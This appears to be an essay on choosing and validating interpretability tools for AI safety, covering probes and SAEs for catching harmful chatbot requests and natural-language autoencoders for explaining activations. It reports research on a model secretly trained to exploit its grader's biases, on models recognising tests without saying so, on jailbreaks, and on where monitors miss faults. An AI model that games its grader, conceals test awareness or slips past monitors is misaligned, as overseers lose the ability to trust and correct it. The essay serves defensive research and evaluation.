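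The best reason to want full, or nearly full, understanding of what a model computes is that finding no fault would then be good evidence that there is none. Proxy tasks can only measure how well a tool finds faults that somebody has thought of. DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it openly reasons that it should lie. Such a detector would do very well on a benchmark full of open admissions but fail against real deception. Amodei makes a related argument about jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. People can now find them only by trial and error, but with a clear view of the model's insides they might be able to block all of them systematically.

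These are good arguments for funding long-term research, but they don't help much with choosing a tool now, because nobody has a nearly complete account of any large model. A fault could be in the part of the model that a partial account leaves unexplained, so a method that produces one should have to pass the same tests as a simpler tool.

### Choosing a monitor for harmful requests

Suppose a company wants to catch harmful requests to its chatbot. It gets a million requests a day, of which about 1,000 are harmful, and its reviewers can read 6,000. The company has to decide which requests to send to them, so it needs a score for each request. Writing down the decision already excludes some tools, such as those that only produce an inventory of the model's concepts.

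The company then has to decide which error matters most, which here is probably missing a harmful request, within the limit on how many requests the reviewers can read. Accuracy is a poor measure for this. A monitor that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate. One that catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones is only 99.5% accurate, but it sends the reviewers about 5,900 requests, including 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones. The company should therefore compare monitors by the share of harmful requests they catch when each flags 0.5% of harmless ones.

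The company should next try the methods that take the least work. A keyword filter takes an afternoon to build. A linear probe should come after that, because probes beat SAEs at almost exactly this job in Google DeepMind's tests. If the probe is good enough, the company can stop there. It should also try asking a small language model whether the request is harmful, because that requires no access to activations.

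If somebody proposes an SAE latent instead, the company needs a random control, since SAEs with random directions have done surprisingly well at detecting concepts. Choosing the best of many latents can produce a good score by luck alone. Suppose a dictionary has 73,728 latents, all unrelated to harm, and each classifies requests at random. On 100 labelled requests, the best latent would typically get about 71 right. Running the same search on a random dictionary, or with shuffled labels, shows how much of the real latent's score comes from this kind of luck.

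As another control, the company could train the same probe on activations from a copy of the model with random weights, to test whether the probe depends on anything the model has learned. If the new probe did nearly as well, the original might be responding to particular words. A researcher trying to show that the model recognises harm would then have to give up the claim, but the company could keep its monitor as long as the probe also works on requests phrased in new ways.

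To find out whether the probe catches kinds of harm it wasn't trained on, the company should hold back whole categories of request. If it splits its examples at random, requests about explosives will appear in both the training and test sets, and the company will learn little about how the probe handles a new kind of harm. It could instead train without any requests about explosives and test on those, then do the same with other topics, other languages and last week's traffic. Each test also needs enough examples. A probe that catches all 60 requests of a new kind could still be missing up to about 5% of such requests, and to rule out a miss rate above 1%, it would have to catch all of about 300.

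Before seeing the results, the company should write down what would make it drop the tool. It might decide to use an SAE only if it catches at least two percentage points more of the held-back harmful requests than the probe does, and to replace any monitor whose catch rate falls below 80% in a monthly check. Without such a record, it is easy to excuse a poor result by changing the tool's stated purpose afterwards. If the company later wants to look for kinds of abuse it hasn't imagined, that is a new decision, and an SAE might be a good choice for it. Once reviewers have found a new kind of abuse, they can label examples and train a probe.

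### Tools that turn activations into text

The most likely next default is a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one at Anthropic from two copies of the model they wanted to study. The first copy receives an activation *h* and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts both to minimise the average of

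$$\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(\mathrm{AV}(h))\rVert^2$$

where AV is the copy that writes and AR the copy that rebuilds. As Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains, nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so researchers can't check a description directly and use the quality of the reconstruction instead. To get readable text at all, they first trained both copies on summaries written by another model. Descriptions then accounted for 30–40% of the variance in the activations, rising to 60–80% after the main training.

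This resembles the kind of score that DeepMind's team regretted relying on, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the tool on practical problems. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred early on that the user's first language was Russian, so the researchers looked for, and found, faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

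In a more formal test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had secretly trained to exploit the known biases of its grader. Agents with the new tool could find the root cause without seeing the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. A simple baseline did well here too. When agents could search the text from the model's first stage of training, which included documents about the biases, the search was enough and the new tool added nothing. The researchers had also extended an existing scoring guide to credit evidence from inside the model. This was reasonable because the old guide undervalued such reports, but it probably favoured their tool.

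The tool has passed one kind of random control. The researchers edited a description to say that a certain answer would be penalised instead of rewarded, turned both versions back into activations, and shifted the model's activations along the difference between them. This changed the model's answers more than a random shift did. In another experiment, on a rhyming poem, the same technique worked only about half the time.

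The results are mixed on data where the right answer is roughly known. The researchers ran the tool on 50 tokens from each of many transcripts and flagged a transcript if any of the 50 descriptions described the model as thinking it was in a test. They flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, and both were conversations about designing tests. In 10 of 16 actual tests, they flagged more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. But the share of transcripts flagged does not estimate how often a model recognises a test, as the researchers say. If each description had a 0.1% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, the rule would wrongly flag 5% of transcripts, and if the chance were 1%, it would wrongly flag 39%.

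The descriptions also contain many false statements. Some mention people or quotations that do not appear in the input text, and this happened about as often at the end of training as at the beginning. Claims are more reliable when they describe broad themes rather than details, or when they recur over several tokens. These findings come from claims about the text, which anyone can check. Safety researchers care about claims about what the model was thinking, and it is much harder to establish whether the findings hold for those. A fluent sentence about a model's intentions is also more persuasive than a saliency map, so there is a greater danger that people will accept an explanation because it sounds plausible.

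Related tools answer questions about an activation instead of describing it. *LatentQA* trains a language model to do this using questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built their own question-answering tools and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by 10%. They also found that a simpler training method, which used less compute, often worked about as well as starting from their new tool.

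These tools are already spreading by the same route as SAEs. Anthropic has released code and trained versions for popular open models, and anyone can try them on Neuronpedia. Lindsey reports that Anthropic bases some of its working monitors on such tools but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) plans a more demanding version, a model trained on many experiments. It would turn a question about another model into a testable criterion and then produce data to meet it. If that works, users would get checkable evidence along with the answer.

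The new tools have undergone more practical tests and more comparisons with simpler methods than SAEs had at the same age. But as with SAEs, failing to find something is weak evidence that it is absent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took most of their measurements from activations two thirds of the way through the model. In the hidden-objective test, versions trained at that depth often named individual biases but never mentioned the grader, which was the root cause. The successful version read a layer just before the middle, where earlier research had already located the concept. An auditor without that research could easily have chosen the usual layer and missed the root cause.
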